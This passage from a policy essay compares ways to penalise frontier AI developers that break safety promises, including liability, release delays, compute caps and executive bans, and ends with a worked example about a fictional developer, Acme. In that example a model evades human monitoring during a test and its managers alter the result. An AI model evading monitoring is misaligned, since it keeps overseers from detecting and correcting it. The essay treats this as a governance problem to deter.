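Another way to make developers pay is to let victims sue them. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) sets out a model bill based on strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, compares frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives. Its bill would apply when a frontier model caused any of the following, in one event or over 12 months:

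- the deaths of at least 100 people
- serious injury to at least 500
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- at least $1 billion in property damage

Under the bill, victims would not have to prove that the model was defective, and a developer could not argue in its defense that the model had acted on its own. A company that published a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Contracts that shifted the cost to smaller businesses would be void, and attorneys general could seek civil penalties. But the bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which, by Kaplan's figures, would exclude most of the Claude models released in 2026.

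Amodei prefers liability based on fault. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which he wrote that companies should pay when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", and that obeying AI regulations should not protect them from being sued. Amodei also thinks liability is not enough without regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees.

The institute's best argument for strict liability is that victims can't see a developer's private decisions, so they would struggle to prove carelessness. Strict liability also rewards a developer for running useful tests that it never promised to run. But fault-based liability is more closely tied to safety commitments, because a skipped test could be the victims' best evidence under Amodei's rule, whereas a strictly liable developer pays whether or not it kept its promises.

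Neither rule punishes a skipped test that happens to do no harm, and neither can make a developer pay out more than it owns.

### Delaying a release

Amodei's June essay proposes the strongest controls on releases. He would regulate frontier models like aircraft, with compulsory outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. A government agency could do the testing, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If a model failed, the government could block or reverse its release. Amodei also wants protections against political favouritism, which is understandable because the government had blacklisted his company that spring.

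By November he had extended the idea to training and internal use. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) supports giving the government this power but expects constant arguments over its use, because the science of assessing AI risks is still poor. If developers could choose and pay private testers, a tester that failed too many models might lose its customers.

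Delaying a developer's next model could punish it for breaking a promise about an earlier one, even if the next model was safe. Blocking a dangerous model is a safety measure instead, and could happen to a developer that had kept all its promises. During a delay, customers would keep the old model but wait longer for a better and possibly safer one.

A team banned from the postseason can never play the tournament it missed, whereas a developer ordered to delay a model can still sell it later and improve it in the meantime. The developer could also announce a falsely early release date, so that a three-month delay only covers testing it had already planned. To prevent this, a regulator could start the delay on the day an auditor confirms that the model is ready. The regulator would also have to decide whether the developer could use the model internally, since a company that uses its best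 model for research during the delay may lose very little.

### Capping computing power

A cap on computing power for research would weaken a developer gradually, as scholarship cuts weaken a team. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap for the whole industry rather than as a punishment, but a regulator could apply the same method to one offender. Developers would regularly disclose how they used their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures.

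In one example, a developer initially uses 64% of its computing power to make models more capable and 19% to serve customers. After the change, it uses 19% for capabilities and 51% for customers. The share for safety and other research rises from 4% to 11%.

The cap has an advantage over scholarship cuts, which take places away from athletes who did nothing wrong. Customers would get faster service, and the company's income might rise at first. The cap would hurt the company later, as rivals released better models.

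Checking compliance with the cap is harder than counting scholarships, because a developer could label research as serving customers. Larsen and Dean close one loophole by also counting the customer traffic that a developer uses for training. But a developer with efficient algorithms could still make a lot of progress under the cap.

### Barring the people responsible

American courts can already bar people who commit securities fraud from running listed companies. A similar order, the counterpart of the NCAA's show-cause order, could stop an executive who concealed a failed safety test from working for any frontier developer. Of the six penalties, this one most directly targets the person who made the decision, and customers would hardly notice it.

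The NCAA's orders work because nearly all coaching jobs in major college sport are at member schools. An AI executive under a similar order would have more alternatives, such as working for a foreign company, an investment fund or a start-up too small for the law to cover. Informal advice to former colleagues would be very hard to detect.

A company might also blame a junior employee. To prevent this, a law could copy the NCAA's rule on head coaches and require each developer to name, in advance, a senior executive responsible for its safety commitments. The law would have to allow a defence for executives whose employees deceived them, or few careful people would take the job.

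### Promises between rivals

Developers could also agree on limits among themselves. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, on 30 November 2026, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on the limits and to require safeguards before each further step, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

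In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) discuss limits based on Pachocki's measure, which is how well a model predicts text. They think these limits would help, but less than other ways of slowing development. They point out that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so it could stay within the limit.

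Anthropic announced its training delay on the same day. The company had decided that its next models needed better alignment and better protection against theft, and it moved the start of pretraining from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

A breach of either plan would be hard to penalise. If Anthropic started training in December, it would only be changing its own schedule. Investors or a state attorney general might have a case if the announcement had misled people, but they would have to show that it was false when Amodei made it. If Anthropic wrote the delay into the framework it publishes under California's SB 53, the state could seek a fine of up to $1 million. OpenAI hasn't set its limits yet, so it can't currently be penalised for breaking them.

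The companies could create a penalty by contract. Each could put, say, $5 billion into an account run by a neutral body and forfeit the money if it crossed an agreed limit. But competitors would then be punishing one another for improving their products too quickly, which looks a lot like a cartel. The NCAA lost much of its power over athletes' pay because its rules were also agreements between competitors.

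On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for allegedly agreeing to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they want an injunction and three times their losses. Their case relies almost entirely on public statements, and treats Amodei's September essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

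The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*. Anthropic's training delay therefore looks safe, while OpenAI's proposal invites the kind of agreement the plaintiffs are suing over. The suit may well fail, because chief executives can support the same idea without agreeing to act on it. But it gives every company's lawyers a reason to keep its promises vague, which makes them hard to enforce.

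The government could remove this obstacle by granting an exemption or by setting the limits in law. Companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption so that they can slow down together, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. If a law set the limits, developers would be obeying the government rather than one another, and a public body could impose the penalties.

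The administration has so far preferred voluntary promises. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that on 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

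### What a six-week delay costs and what it buys

A penalty that is expensive for a developer may do little to make the public safer. Anthropic's voluntary delay gives some idea of what a similar penalty would do. If the company's revenue would otherwise triple every year, delaying all of its growth by six weeks would cost about 12% of revenue, or around $8 billion a year on sales of $68 billion. This is close to the most the delay could cost.

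Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to Reuters figures that Parekh (2026) quotes in *AI*. Investors may have been reacting to something else, or may have thought better security was worth six weeks.

The safety benefit looks tiny. In the AI Futures Project's model, dangerous capabilities arrive a median of only two to three days later, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay postpones one stage of training, while Anthropic's researchers continue their other work. The project estimates that rules limiting research itself would be much more effective.

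| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later |
| 60–90-day wait before using each new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | Rapid self-improvement by AI begins about a year later |

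Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei wants a law to require the longer one. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are modest because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

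These figures come from people who want to slow AI development a great deal. The figures also depend on how quickly AI will speed up its own development, which nobody knows. The order of the measures is more believable than the exact numbers. The estimates for the longer-lasting rules assume that developers follow them for a long time, so a three-month penalty for one company would achieve much less.

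A penalty doesn't have to slow AI down to be useful, since a fine can deter without delaying anything. A six-week delay could therefore be a reasonable punishment even though it is a poor safety measure. A wait before internal use could burden the company little while benefiting everyone else, and it makes more sense as a rule for all developers than as a punishment for one.

### One developer, three breaches

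The scale might work as follows for a hypothetical developer, Acme, with revenue of $40 billion a year. The regulator can take Acme's profit from a breach and fine it 5% of revenue, or $2 billion. These numbers and those that follow are invented.

In its first breach, Acme skips a cybersecurity test it had promised to run and gains $1 billion by releasing a model early. Its managers think there is a 30% chance that the regulator will find out, so the expected penalty is 0.30 × $3 billion = $900 million, slightly less than the gain. After the release, Acme's lawyers put the chance at 40%, and Acme has to decide whether to confess.

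| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Hide the breach | 0.40 × $3 billion = $1.2 billion |
| Report it, with no discount | $3 billion |
| Report it, with half the fine waived | $2 billion |
| Report it, with the whole fine waived | $1 billion |

To get Acme to confess, the regulator has to waive nearly all of the fine; halving it is not enough. Acme still surrenders the $1 billion, so it gains nothing from the breach. It reports the skipped test and accepts a monitor for three years.

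The timing of the discount matters. NCAA schools can get lighter penalties by cooperating after they are caught. If Acme could halve its fine the same way, the expected cost of hiding would fall to 0.40 × $2 billion = $800 million, and skipping the test would be profitable even with a 40% chance of detection.

Acme could exploit even a well-timed discount. If the regulator could prove only $600 million of the gain, Acme could break the rule, confess immediately and keep $400 million. It could do this repeatedly unless the regulator limited the discount to, say, one serious breach every five years. Managers might also avoid asking whether a test had taken place, so that they would have nothing to report. The discount should therefore depend on when the company ought to have known about the breach.

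**The second breach.** Eighteen months later, a new Acme model evades human monitoring in a test. Managers alter the result and release the model, which brings in an extra $3 billion in profit. The monitor has raised the chance of detection to 50%, but if Acme would only have to surrender the profit and pay another $2 billion fine when caught, its expected penalty is $2.5 billion, less than it gains. The regulator can also delay Acme's next release by three months, which would cost the company $4 billion. Whether Acme is deterred depends on how likely it thinks the delay is.

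| Rule for a second breach | Chance of a delay after detection | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The panel chooses freely | 10% | $2.7 billion |
| The panel must publish reasons for leniency | 50% | $3.5 billion |
| The delay is automatic | 100% | $4.5 billion |

The expected penalty exceeds Acme's $3 billion gain only if Acme expects a delay in more than a quarter of detected cases. Under the first rule, Acme can expect to profit from altering the result.

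An automatic delay deters most in this example, but the dispute would then be over whether a second breach had happened. Acme would try to settle the first case as a minor matter that didn't count, draw out the second until the five-year limit had passed, or move its new model into a separate company. The panel might also find no breach, to avoid imposing a penalty it considered too harsh. Anthropic's original policy, which included a promise to pause, had a similar weakness.

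If a panel must explain its leniency, it can still make exceptions for unusual cases, but it can also start giving the same explanation every time. "Unique circumstances" became a familiar phrase in NCAA decisions. The duty to explain would be stronger if the law listed the acceptable reasons and let an outside body, such as a court, send back weak explanations. Because Acme concealed a dangerous result, the best choice is probably an automatic delay with a short list of exceptions, such as a release that fixes a security flaw.

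An employee tells the monitor about the altered result. Acme surrenders $3 billion, pays the $2 billion fine and loses three months. The executive who ordered the change can't work for a frontier developer for five years.

Acme commits its third breach during the delay, when it releases a new model and calls it an update to an old one. Customers notice that the model is far better, and the regulator finds out within days. The regulator limits Acme's computing power for capabilities research to a third of the previous level for a year, which costs the company about $6 billion. If Acme ignores the cap, the regulator can ban it from training new models for a year, which would cost $80 billion.

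If Acme thinks resisting the cap brings a 10% chance of the ban, resisting has an expected cost of $8 billion, so Acme accepts the cap. If it thinks the chance is only 5%, the expected cost is $4 billion, so Acme resists. The regulator would then have to choose a cap that costs Acme less or convince Acme that it really would impose the ban.
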